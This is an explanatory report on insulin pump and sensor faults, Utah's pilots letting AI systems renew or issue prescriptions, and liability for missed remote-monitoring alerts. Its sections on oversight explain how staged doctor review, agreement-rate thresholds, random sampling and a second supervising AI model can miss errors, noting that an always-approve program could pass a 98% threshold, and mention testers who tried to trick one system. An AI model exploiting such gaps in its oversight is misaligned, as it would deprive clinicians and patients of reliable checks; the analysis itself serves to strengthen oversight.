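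Users had to find their sensor's serial number, enter it on a website and, if the sensor was affected, throw it away and order a free replacement. They were also told to use a blood glucose meter whenever the sensor's readings did not match their symptoms or expectations. NHS North East London's *Important Field Safety Notice* asked general practices to tell patients to check their own sensors. The British letter from Abbott (2025) listed a helpline that closed at 8 p.m. on weekdays and 5 p.m. at weekends, while American users could reach a live chat at any hour.

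Comparing readings with symptoms only works for someone who is awake and can feel the difference, so it does not help a sleeping child or a person with dementia. The 20 to 40% of people with type 1 diabetes who have a reduced ability to feel low blood glucose would not suspect the sensor just because they had no symptoms. The app already displays the sensor's serial number, so a manufacturer could have the phone check it against the list of faulty sensors and warn the user directly. The manufacturer could then follow up with anyone who had not replaced theirs.

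The FDA warns that a person who trusts a falsely low reading may eat too much or skip insulin. In New Zealand, Pinnacle Health's *Freestyle Libre 3 Plus sensor manufacturing issue* describes how such readings could make Ypso pumps with the CamAPS algorithm cut insulin delivery without anyone deciding to. Severe events reported there included patients in intensive care with ketoacidosis. Medsafe, the country's regulator, had told all users to check their sensors four days after Abbott's announcement (*Recall of FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus CGM sensors (some batches only)*, 2025). But some faulty sensors were still in circulation in 2026, and suppliers had probably sent some of them out after the recall.

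Pumps have also had faults. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* concerns Tandem's t:slim X2, in which faulty wiring to the speaker that sounds the alarms can stop insulin delivery. In an earlier fault in the Mobi pump, the software wrongly detected a broken motor and stopped delivery. MedTech Dive reports four serious injuries and a letter telling customers to update the software. According to the FDA, a user whose pump had already failed had to silence the alarm, phone the company and switch to backup insulin.

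### People who cannot supervise the device

Some people most need automated insulin delivery because they cannot manage insulin themselves, which also leaves them unable to supervise the device. Reznik and colleagues tested one answer in a small trial of 30 people with type 2 diabetes who struggled with daily injections at home. Participants were randomised either to continue injections or to use an automated pump with training and monitoring by visiting nurses and other staff. *Patient Experience in Older Adults with Diabetes* reports that time in range improved by 27.4 percentage points more in the pump group, and that nobody had severe low blood sugar. Device faults were more common with the pumps but did not affect the results.

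The trial tested the pump and the support together, so some of the benefit may have come from the nurses. It also doesn't establish who would hear an alarm at night. A nurse who visits twice a day for half an hour is there for only one hour in 24, so someone else has to listen for alarms the rest of the time.

Bruttomesso and colleagues say every carer should have training on each device in use, a clear protocol, instructions for solving problems and a number to call. They stress this for patients who have several carers or change carers, as in most care homes and many schools. If a teaching assistant who enters a seven-year-old's lunch into the pump is ill, her replacement needs the same training that morning. A parent who follows the readings from work may see glucose climbing and ring the school office, but cannot operate the pump from there. According to Patient Care Online (2025), the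 American association's standards for 2026 say that users should have enough time to manage their glucose at school and at work. Young children also need a trained adult.

For people with moderate or severe dementia, Galeano and colleagues advise using these systems only with a reliable carer or health worker. They want care homes to have written protocols, staff training and remote support, because staff often do not know how to handle pumps and sensors. Staff can also mistake ketoacidosis for sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. When Tandem corrected the speaker fault, HCAM's *FDA Alert* passed the warning on to nursing and assisted-living homes and reported 59 injuries. Someone at each home then had to know whether any resident wore that pump. For some residents, a pen that records each dose may be the better choice, because a nurse can give the insulin and no pump runs overnight.

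It is much less clear who pays for this help. Galeano and colleagues recommend training and protocols for care homes but don't name a payer. Scotland's health service has funded extra administrative staff so that clinicians have more time to move pump users to automated systems. That money helps patients start treatment, but the alarms continue for years. A home care agency like the one in the English example, whose worker has 20 minutes per visit, would need a contract that pays for her training and for the extra time she needs on a morning when she finds the pump has stopped.

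### Is it fair to make the patient the fallback?

Before automation, people with type 1 diabetes were already responsible for their insulin, using injections and finger-prick tests. Automation reduces that work. In interviews with ORACL participants, many said they slept better and felt free of constant vigilance, although some found the night alarms annoying and others had expected more. In a companion study of 35 people from the CamAPS FX trial, users felt less powerless. After AIDE-T1D, 91% of participants chose to keep the automated system (a table in the same review gives 100%). Many users value being in control and would not want a monitoring centre to make decisions about their bodies. Bruttomesso and colleagues leave the choice to the person who wears the device around the clock, including whether to take a break from it with a safe backup plan.

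But the average relief is modest. A meta-analysis that Galeano and colleagues cite found that automation reduced diabetes distress by 0.16 standard deviations and fear of low blood sugar by 0.34. Users also get less practice managing without automation as it works better. Bruttomesso and colleagues point out that automated systems require less understanding only while the technology works perfectly. If it fails, someone who last tested for ketones two years ago may have to do it at 4 a.m. while feeling ill.

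It seems fair to rely on patients to respond to alarms they can hear and make repairs they have practised, provided that they chose the device and have someone to call. But a patient who agrees to replace blocked tubes has not agreed to detect a factory's defective sensors. The manufacturer is in a much better position to find faults that trigger no alarm, whatever a court might decide about compensation.

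Better sensors could do some of this work. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) authorised the Libre Duo, the first wearable sensor to track both glucose and ketones continuously. In the invented example, it could have sent a ketone alert while the glucose reading still showed 65, giving the man a reason to check with his meter instead of eating the biscuits. However, a manufacturing fault could affect both measurements because they share one device, and somebody must still be awake to respond to the alert.

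## AI systems that renew prescriptions and adjust treatment at home

Insulin pumps calculate doses from sensor readings, but the AI systems that Utah began testing in 2026 rely on conversations with patients. They ask about symptoms, side effects and other drugs, then decide whether to issue a prescription. Licensed professionals used to make that decision, and they still check the systems' decisions for the first patients in each pilot.

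*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) sorts such systems into five levels, A0 to A4. Software at A0 and A1 informs or advises. At A2 it prepares actions, such as prescriptions, and a person has to authorise each one. At A3 it acts within set limits without approval for each action, and at A4 it manages treatment and adapts as it goes. The step from A2 to A3 matters most for responsibility, because from A3 onward the treatment can change before any professional has looked at the case.

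### A voice assistant that changed insulin doses

Software adjusted treatment through conversation several years before the Utah pilots. In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, Nayak and colleagues (2023) randomised 32 American adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start or adjust a once-daily insulin. Half received a smart speaker that asked for their glucose readings and insulin use, then told them what dose to take under rules their clinicians had set. The other half had usual care.

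The median time to reach the right dose was 15 days with the assistant and more than 56 days, the length of the trial, in usual care. By the end, 13 of 16 people with the assistant had their glucose under control, compared with 4 of 16 in usual care. People with the assistant also took their insulin more reliably (83% against 50%), so some of the benefit may have come from the regular reminder rather than the dosing.

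The difference in glucose control is too large to be explained by chance, but 16 users are far too few to show that the method is safe. If the assistant caused severe low blood sugar in 1 in 20 users, there would be a 44% chance that none of the 16 had it.

### How the software renews a prescription

State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) explains. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend some of the state's licensing rules for a year so that a company can test a product. Its first agreement to do this for prescription renewals was with Doctronic, a company known for its free health chatbot. They signed it in October 2025, and the state announced the pilot on 6 January 2026. A renewal costs the patient $4, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a commentary by the law firm Dinsmore.

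Suppose the 78-year-old woman with heart failure lives in Utah and is running out of furosemide, her diuretic. Furosemide is one of about 190 drugs that Doctronic may renew. Utah's contract with the company, the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out the procedure. She proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle. The software compares the label with Surescripts, a record of dispensed prescriptions, and asks whether the drug is working, whether she has side effects, what else she takes and whether her health has changed. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, the software can send her pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days.

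The AI system is not allowed to change the dose, start a new drug or renew a controlled substance. If the patient mentions that her ankles are swollen and she has gained 2.1 kg, it should escalate the case to a Doctronic doctor. She can also ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI system produced the renewal and can also send it to a Doctronic doctor.

### What the software does not know

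A dispensing record shows which drugs a patient collected, but not her kidney function, her potassium level or whether a hospital doctor stopped the tablets last week. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) acknowledges that such gaps matter most in long-term disease, which is what the pilot covers.

The memo recommends requiring Doctronic to offer both to obtain the patient's health record and to hold a free video visit before renewing a prescription, and to record why a patient declined. It prefers this to a stricter rule that would require one or the other before any renewal, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and the stricter rule could exclude many of them. The memo also points out that telehealth doctors, pharmacists and doctors covering for colleagues often renew drugs with little information. That comparison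 is partly fair, but a pharmacist's emergency supply is meant to last until someone can reach the prescriber, while Doctronic replaces the prescriber for that renewal.

The memo's other reason, that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, is hard to accept because the list includes furosemide. Doctors regularly test kidney function and potassium levels in heart failure patients who take it. The memo itself proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill for chlorthalidone, another diuretic, but nothing similar for furosemide.

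After members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns, the Office also proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug. Patients on three anti-clotting drugs would have to answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor after about 90 days. These changes are sensible, but the Office proposed them after the pilot had been running for months.

### Who checks, and when

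Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, goes beyond renewals because its software issues first prescriptions. Patients with mild to moderate acne pay $4.99 a month, answer questions and upload photographs of their face. The software analyses the photographs and chooses a cream or another skin treatment. Anything else goes to a clinician, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

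A third company, Legion, renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. All three pilots loosen the doctor's review in stages:

| Pilot | Doctor reviews before issue | Doctor reviews after issue | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | A weekly sample |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | A monthly random sample |

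*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) is the source for Nolla's middle stage. The company's medical adviser told KSL that this stage would cover "the next approximately 500" patients, up to about the 600th. Dinsmore describes Doctronic's first stage as 250 renewals for each class of drug, but the contract's figure is 250 patients in total.

Doctronic has moved through its stages slowly. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that an AI system was prescribing with "no doctor required". *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that, on 4 November, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request. Either few patients have used the service or the state wants more evidence before it drops this requirement. The original 12 months ended in October, so the state has presumably granted the one extension the contract allows.

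#### Why 98% agreement can mislead

Legion's software must agree with the reviewing doctor in more than 98% of cases to leave its first stage, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The second stage requires more than 99%. Most renewal requests are probably appropriate, so a program that approved every request could still have a high agreement rate. If a doctor would refuse only four of the first 250 requests, such a program would agree with the doctor 98.4% of the time and pass the first stage.

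Doctronic's contract partly deals with this by requiring separate agreement rates for approvals and refusals, so a program that never refused anything would be easy to spot. It would be more useful to know how often the software would have approved requests that doctors refused.

Even if doctors find no serious mistakes in Nolla's first stage of 100 patients, the true rate of such mistakes could be as high as 3%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. For Doctronic's first stage of 250 patients, the limit is 1.2%. Nolla tested its system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, but this helps only to the extent that those cases resemble the people who now sign up.

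### What a weekly sample can find

In a hypothetical example, an AI service issues 400 prescriptions a week. A doctor checks a random 20 of them, or 5%, and recognises every error in that sample. If the error rate is p, the chance of finding at least one error in a week's sample is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰.

| Error rate | Wrong prescriptions a week | Chance that the week's sample contains one | Weeks until the chance reaches 95% |
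|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 64% | 3 |
| 1% | 4 | 18% | 15 |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 2% | 150 |

In each row, the service issues about 60 wrong prescriptions before the doctor can be 95% sure of having seen one. To be that sure, the doctor needs a sample that contains about three errors on average, and checking 5% of prescriptions gives that average after 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60 errors. Checking 10% would halve the number to 30. If the doctor checks 5% but recognises only half of the errors, the number doubles to 120.

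Sampling is therefore good at finding common faults but poor at finding rare ones. At 0.1%, the 150 weeks would be longer than a one-year pilot, even with an extension. Sixty mistakes with acne cream might mean sore skin for 60 people, but the same number with a drug that prevents clots could cause a fatal bleed.

Checking a sample of prescriptions is also a slow way to detect that the software has become less accurate. Suppose an update doubles the error rate from 1% to 2%, and the service investigates whenever a doctor finds two or more errors among the 80 prescriptions checked in four weeks. The service would miss the change in about half of those four-week periods. If the error rate stayed at 1%, it would still investigate needlessly in about one period in five.

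A service can check renewals more effectively without hiring more doctors if it concentrates on the riskier prescriptions. It could check every anticoagulant renewal but very few vitamin renewals, and return to full review for a few hundred patients after each update to the AI system. It could also follow up every patient who goes to hospital within a month of a renewal, because these cases are more likely to reveal a mistake than cases chosen at random.

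### One AI system supervising another

Software can review every patient conversation, which doctors cannot do at this scale. Under the contract, Doctronic uses a second AI model to review all conversations for safety and runs automatic checks for dangerous drug combinations.

ARPA-H, a US agency that funds health research, wants to extend this idea through ADVOCATE, its programme to develop AI agents for heart care. The patient-facing agent is meant to answer questions and help manage treatment, including drugs, at any hour. A separate AI system would supervise its safety and performance, and clinicians would take the cases that the agent should not handle alone. The agency wants the FDA to authorise the result. The agent would do more than Doctronic's, which may only continue a treatment that somebody else has chosen.

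A supervising system helps more when it has the information the first one lacked. Suppose the first system makes 100 errors, and the supervisor catches 90% of those that can be detected from the conversation. If all 100 can be detected, ten remain. If half happened because a blood test was missing and can't be detected from the conversation, the supervisor catches 45 and 55 remain. For the woman on furosemide, a recent potassium result might help more than a second model.

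### Who answers for the prescription

Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) explains that the doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for problems with it. Doctronic's renewals also carry a person's name, but the contract lets the named prescriber have no contact with the patient, and in the later stages the prescriber may never have seen the request. The state's licensing division will not take action against a named prescriber who has had no contact with the patient for relying on the AI system.

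This protection applies only if the prescriber does not deal directly with the patient or another provider. A careful doctor would phone the woman to ask about her ankles, but a named prescriber who did so would lose the protection. The state probably wanted ordinary rules to apply as soon as a doctor takes part in someone's care, but the condition also gives a doctor who is worried about her licence a reason not to call.

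Doctronic is "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the service, and the contract leaves patients free to sue. Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts had not yet decided whether the company behind an AI system bears the same responsibility as a doctor.

Utah found a clause in Doctronic's terms of service under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Another clause limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its May memo, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the limit for renewals. The Office had learned from this when it wrote its contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). Nolla may not exclude liability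 for harm from its software's output, and it had to submit its terms before the launch.

#### Side effects between prescriptions

Nolla checks in with its patients every week and transfers those who are doing badly to a clinician. Its medical adviser says clinicians are available by telehealth around the clock. Doctronic's software asks about side effects when the patient requests a renewal, which may be only once in 90 days. If furosemide makes the woman dizzy in the second week, she has to contact somebody herself.

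She may well call her cardiologist, who might not know about the renewal. The workflow in Doctronic's contract has no step for telling the doctor who first prescribed the drug. The state also exempted the AI system from the telehealth rule that requires providers to create a medical record and share it with the patient. Doctronic logs each decision for later review, but a log held by the company is of little use to the cardiologist when the patient calls. Notifying the treating clinician of every renewal would take little effort, and that clinician might notice that another doctor had stopped the drug.

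### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it went live. They argued that a professional must reassess the patient at every refill, because the dose may need adjusting or the drug may no longer work. Without this reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

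The state refused the next day. Officials answered in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, that medical specialists had vetted the plan and that the board's role was advisory. They invited the board to examine the pilot's data. State officials told KSL that board members did take part in developing Nolla's pilot.

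In its proposal to the state, Doctronic notes that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, whereas the board describes what a clinician ought to do. Both can be right, but how the results should be judged depends on which is used as the standard. An AI system that asks eight sets of questions may be more thorough than a tired doctor working through renewal requests, and still miss what a proper appointment would find.

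The state's answer, that a doctor sees each renewal first, also works only for the first stage. In later stages, doctors review renewals afterwards or check a sample.

Others want to remove the doctor from the individual case altogether. The Cicero Institute, a policy group, has written a model law under which a state would license a company to provide care through AI, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). If the state did not decide within 90 days, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence based on its sworn statement. Earlier versions of the law failed in Idaho and Iowa. *American Medical Association rolls out governance framework for agentic AI solutions* (Gleeson, 2026) reports that in October the association published its own framework for governing AI agents.

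### What the pilots have shown so far

The published results are limited. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found weaknesses, but the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

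These findings come from a stage when a practitioner authorised every request, so they cannot show how safe the system is when used without that approval. The Office also did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, though users and pharmacists had mentioned immediate answers, service in several languages and convenience.

Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which its software and the clinician agreed on the treatment plan 99.2% of the time and on the leading diagnosis 81% of the time. The company's chief executive co-wrote the study. Urgent care also differs from renewal, where most requests should be approved and the hard part is spotting the exceptions.

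Utah brought in outside evaluators in October, when it announced Nolla's pilot and others (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The evaluators will be most useful if they can compare patients' health with that of similar people who renew in the ordinary way, because agreement between software and doctors cannot show whether patients took their tablets more regularly.

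### What "clinician in the loop" means

Companies and officials often reassure patients that a clinician remains "in the loop". In Doctronic's case, the phrase could describe four quite different jobs:

| Job | What the clinician sees | When | What the clinician can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before issue | The patient's answers and the proposed renewal | Before the pharmacy receives it | Everything, including refusing it |
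| Review after issue | The same | When the patient may already have the tablets | Can warn the patient or pharmacy |
| Monthly sample | The same, for one renewal in 10 or 20 | Up to weeks later | Mainly the system's future decisions |
| Escalation | A case that the software or a person has flagged | Before a decision | Everything, for that case |

Once a case is escalated, the doctor has full power to decide, but automatic escalation happens only when the software identifies the case as difficult. If it misclassifies a patient's breathlessness as ordinary tiredness, it will not alert a doctor.

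Utah is trying to define proper oversight in law. On 24 November the state published a draft for its 2027 legislative session, described in Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The draft would define "meaningful review" as a licensed provider evaluating the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches them, with the ability to change or reject it. This would exclude checking only a sample, checking afterwards, confirming only that a form is complete, and letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it. It would also exclude review by someone with too many cases or too little time or information.

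By that definition, only the first stage of each Utah pilot includes meaningful review of every case. The later stages could still be lawful, because the draft would allow such systems to operate under a special agreement with the state. But officials could no longer describe the sampling stage as the same kind of oversight applied to fewer cases.

The first stage does not end automatically. At a hypothetical $150 an hour, Doctronic's $4 fee pays for 96 seconds of a doctor's time, with nothing left for the software or the identity check. That is enough time to compare a drug name with a list of interactions, but hardly enough to read a long conversation and phone the patient to ask why the last refill was late. A company that wants to keep its price low therefore has a strong reason to reach the later stages, as would a company that Medicare pays a fixed sum under its ACCESS model.

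Reviewers may also agree too readily with a recommendation that is already on the screen. The state could test for this by having some doctors decide before they see the software's answer, and by adding a few invented requests that they should refuse. If doctors approve those requests, their agreement with the software is only weak evidence that it is right.

AI phone calls can make clinicians' responsibilities clearer. In 2025, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta reported on voice agents that called about 2,000 mostly older patients to collect blood pressure readings. When a reading was out of range or a patient had symptoms such as chest pain, the agent passed the call to a nurse or medical assistant, immediately if it was urgent and otherwise within 24 hours. Staff knew which cases they were responsible for and how quickly they had to respond, and no treatment changed until a person had decided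 on it. The study had no control group, so it cannot show that the calls improved patients' health.

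## Who is liable when a warning is missed

Doctronic's contract leaves patients in Utah free to sue, but that right is of little use unless a patient can name a defendant and prove a case. After a missed warning, whether the patient can do either depends on where the warning stopped.

In this invented case, the 78-year-old woman with heart failure steps on her scale at 6.30 p.m. on a Friday. She weighs 72.3 kg, 2.1 kg more than on Tuesday, and nobody contacts her. On Sunday night an ambulance takes her to hospital with fluid in her lungs. She comes home nine days later, too weak to climb her stairs. Her hospital runs the monitoring service, and a vendor supplies the scale and the software. There are three versions of what went wrong:

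- The software raised no alert. Since a recent update, it had compared each weight only with the previous day's, so a gain spread over three days never crossed the limit.
- The software raised an alert at 6.31 p.m., but the nurses had gone home at five and would not be back until Monday.
- A nurse on an evening shift read the alert, put the gain down to a heavy meal and closed it without phoning.

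In England and the United States, a patient who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, fell below the required standard and caused her harm.

### The nurse who closed the alert

A nurse who reviews a patient's readings clearly owes that patient a duty of care, so the dispute is about the standard of care the nurse had to meet. In England, under the Bolam case of 1957, a nurse is not negligent if a responsible body of nurses would have done the same. Since the Bolitho case of 1997, that body's opinion must also withstand logical analysis. Courts in American states generally ask what a reasonably competent nurse would have done, and a jury usually decides after hearing experts from both sides.

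The nurse could defend her reading of the alert. In the simulations by Cuba Gyllensten and colleagues, experienced clinicians often disagreed about whether an alert needed action, so her lawyers could probably find experts who would also have suspected a heavy meal. They would find it harder to explain why she did not ring and ask, especially if the service's protocol required a call.

Who is liable changes little if software had graded the alert as low priority. The main English guidance is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, July 2026), a legal statement written for the industry-led UK Jurisdiction Taskforce. According to an analysis by the law firm Clyde & Co, *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the Bolam test still applies. A professional who does not understand the tool, or does not properly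 oversee its output, risks a finding of negligence. The statement is not law, but judges have adopted earlier ones from the same group, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*.

The nurse's employer normally pays the compensation. An English NHS trust also has a "non-delegable" duty to its patients, so it remains liable for careless treatment even if it hired a vendor to read the alerts. In the United States, a vendor that employs the nurse would be liable as her employer. Whether the doctor's practice is also liable depends on the state, on how much the practice controlled her work, and often on whether the patient reasonably believed she worked for the practice.

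### The alert that waited until Monday

If nobody read the alert, nobody made a bad decision about this patient on Friday evening, so her claim would be about how the hospital set up the service and why it enrolled her.

Receiving data does not by itself create a duty to read it at once. A cardiologist whose patient emails him a month of smartwatch readings, unasked, has probably not agreed to monitor her, though if he opens the file and sees something dangerous, he has to respond sensibly. But a hospital that gives a patient a scale and asks her to use it every day has invited her to rely on the readings. It would struggle to deny a duty to read them, so the dispute would be about how soon it should have done so.

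Germany's national rules allow weekday-only review for ordinary heart failure monitoring, and Dutch hospitals use it too, which would help an English hospital under the Bolam test. But the German rules also provide weekend review for patients at higher risk. If the woman had left hospital only a week earlier, her lawyer would ask why she was in a weekday service. The American College of Cardiology (2026) advises practices to notify team members when nobody has acted on a result or message in time, and to check every quarter that alerts and the responses to them are on record. A service that let alerts wait with no such backup would have to explain why.

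Mandagere (2026) writes in *You could be liable for not using AI* that very few cases about harm from AI have reached the English courts. No English judgment has come to light on an unread alert from home monitoring, with or without AI.

The closest American examples involve Holter monitors, portable heart recorders that patients usually wear for a day or two. *Sudden Cardiac Death Brings $1 Million Settlement* (Cappiello, 2020) describes a 71-year-old woman who died after a recording had shown a life-threatening rhythm. The lawsuit claimed that the finding required immediate admission. *Risks Associated with Remote Patient Monitoring Systems*, a case study from the malpractice insurer COPIC, concerns a 61-year-old woman with heart failure. She complained in 2025 that her cardiologist had not responded to recorded arrhythmias and that she had a stroke as a result. Patients do bring such claims,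 but the first case ended in a settlement, which sets no precedent, and the second is an unproven complaint. Neither case addresses whether a service may leave an alert unread over a weekend.

Courts have more experience with monitoring inside hospitals. In 2017 a Connecticut jury awarded $5.8 million against a hospital that had allegedly failed to monitor a man after heart surgery, according to LexisNexis' *Connecticut State Jury Finds Deviation In Standard Of Care* (2017). But a hospital ward has staff at night, so the verdict is a poor guide to what a patient at home can expect.

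#### What a notice about office hours achieves

Suppose the hospital's leaflet states that nurses read the data from Monday to Friday, 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., and that patients who feel worse at other times should phone the out-of-hours service. The leaflet helps the hospital because it defines what the service offers and gives the patient another way to get help.

A notice that monitoring runs only on weekdays would not protect a hospital that had been careless in choosing a weekday service for the patient. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, English hospitals and businesses cannot use a notice to exclude liability for death or injury caused by negligence. Many American courts also refuse to enforce such terms in medical care. In Tunkl v Regents of the University of California (1963), California's Supreme Court rejected a release that a hospital had made a patient sign on admission.

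A misleading message could worsen the hospital's position. In Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust (2018), a receptionist told a man with a head injury that he would wait four or five hours, when a nurse would have seen him within 30 minutes. He went home, deteriorated and suffered permanent brain damage. The UK Supreme Court held the trust liable for the wrong information. If the woman's app answered her Friday reading with "Your care team has received this", she could argue by analogy that the message had encouraged her to wait. A safer message would be "A nurse will see this on Monday. If you are breathless or your ankles are swelling, phone this number now."

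#### When the patient does not measure

If the woman had skipped Friday's reading, the hospital would argue that she was partly to blame. English courts can reduce compensation by the patient's share of the fault, so if a judge put her share at 20%, an award of £50,000 would become £40,000. Most American states make similar reductions, though in many of them the patient gets nothing once her share reaches or passes half. In a few states, she gets nothing if she was at fault at all.

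The hospital's argument that the patient is at fault for not sending readings is weaker than it looks, because missing data is also a warning. A patient may skip the scale because she is too breathless to stand on it, and it would be unfair to call that careless. If the hospital had planned to phone after two days without readings and did not, its failure to follow its own procedure would count against it. It would have a better case against a patient who was well, understood the instructions and ignored several reminders.

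### Would a call on Friday have kept her at home?

A careless hospital is not liable for harm the patient would have suffered anyway. In Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital (1968), a casualty doctor did not examine a man who had unknowingly drunk arsenic in his tea. The man died, and his widow lost her claim because treatment would have come too late.

English courts decide whether a missed warning caused the harm on the balance of probabilities, which makes the result all or nothing. Suppose a call and an extra diuretic on Friday would have kept 40 of 100 patients like her out of hospital. She would get nothing because her chance was below half, but she would get full compensation if the figure were 60. In Gregg v Scott (2005), a case about a late cancer diagnosis, the House of Lords refused to compensate a patient for a lost chance. Many American states allow such claims in some form,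 and there she could recover roughly 40% of her loss.

She could also argue that the delay made her condition worse, even if it was not the only cause. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the final version of the taskforce's statement added a discussion of this "material contribution" approach and accepts in principle that it can apply to harm from AI. The approach suits heart failure, where fluid builds up gradually. Any readings she took on Saturday and Sunday could be her best evidence, even though nobody looked at them in time, because they would show how fast the fluid built up.

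The hospital could cite the Tele-HF trial, in which weekday monitoring did not reduce deaths or readmissions, while the patient could cite TIM-HF2, in which a centre staffed day and night reduced days lost. Both trials report averages, so her doctors' evidence about her own lungs, kidneys and medication would probably matter more.

### The alert that never appeared

If the software sent no alert, the nurses had nothing to respond to. The patient could sue the vendor for releasing an update without testing whether it detected weight gain spread over several days. She would have to prove what a careful software company would have done, and most of the evidence would be on the vendor's computers.

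She could also sue the hospital. Shoosmiths' *New tech, old law* describes the taskforce's example of an NHS trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool. The trust cannot avoid liability for harm from a defect by blaming the developer, although it can seek a contribution from the developer under a 1978 Act. This example seems to help the patient a good deal, but a non-delegable duty traditionally covers other people's carelessness, not every fault in a machine. Clyde & Co expect defendants to argue that a clinician who reasonably relied on a tool was not negligent, even if its output was wrong. The patient would therefore do well to look for a careless step, such as an untested update or the hospital's failure to send a test reading through the system.

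Product liability avoids this problem, because a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without being at fault. In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 would probably cover software built into the scale, but it may not cover software on the vendor's server, where the faulty comparison in this case could have run. The Law Commission is reviewing the definition of a product, but any change may take some time.

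American law varies by state, and courts disagree about whether software on its own is a product. The US Supreme Court also ruled in Riegel v Medtronic (2008) that federal law bars most state-law claims over devices that passed the FDA's full premarket approval. Implanted defibrillators go through that process, but most scales reach the market by an easier route, so a patient monitored with a scale may have a stronger claim than one with a defibrillator.

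#### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes clear that software counts as a product, including programs that run in the cloud. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs earlier ones. The new rules would apply to a scale the woman got in 2025 only if the later update was a "substantial modification", for example one that raised the risk in a way the manufacturer had not foreseen.

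A digital monitoring service can also count as part of the product if it is within the manufacturer's control. The EU's product liability directive gives the example of a health monitoring service that relies on a product's sensors. The directive does not otherwise cover services, so if a nurse misread the alert or nobody was on duty, the claim still falls under national negligence or contract law.

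A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. If the very purpose of a product is to prevent damage, a court must take into account any failure to prevent it. The recitals mention a smoke alarm, and a scale sold to warn of worsening heart failure is much like one.

A missed deterioration does not always mean the software was defective. The common rule of 2 kg in three days misses most deteriorations even when it works as intended. If the vendor promised only that rule and the software applied it correctly, a court might not find a defect just because better methods exist. In the invented case, the update stopped the software from applying the rule at all, which is a much clearer failure.

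The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive helps her in several ways:

| What she shows | What the court then does |
|---|---|
| Enough facts to make her claim plausible | Orders the company to disclose relevant evidence |
| The company did not disclose it | Presumes a defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Presumes a defect |
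| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the harm | Presumes a defect |
| The product is defective, and such a defect typically causes this kind of harm | Presumes the causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Presumes whichever she has shown to be likely |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The woman would ask for the update's test results and the software's log for Friday evening. If the software uses machine learning, she could show that proof is excessively difficult without explaining how the model works.

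The vendor could not avoid liability by showing that an update introduced the fault after the sale, because it controlled the update. A nurse's failure to notice the patient's weight would not reduce what the vendor owes the patient, but the patient's own fault could. The vendor cannot limit its liability to her by contract, so a clause like Doctronic's original cap on damages would not work against a claim under the directive.

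The definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so a hospital that writes its own alert software may face a product claim as well as a negligence claim. Changing one patient's weight limit, which the software allows for, should not turn a hospital into a manufacturer.

A patient normally has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. This start date matters when a failure leaves no trace, as in the Philips case, where the warning to doctors came months or years after the lost events. She also cannot sue more than ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

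The directive gives patients these rights against companies only through national laws. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that new German rules covering apps and AI apply from 9 December. Austria is late. Its government had not yet put a bill before parliament as of 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026) in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

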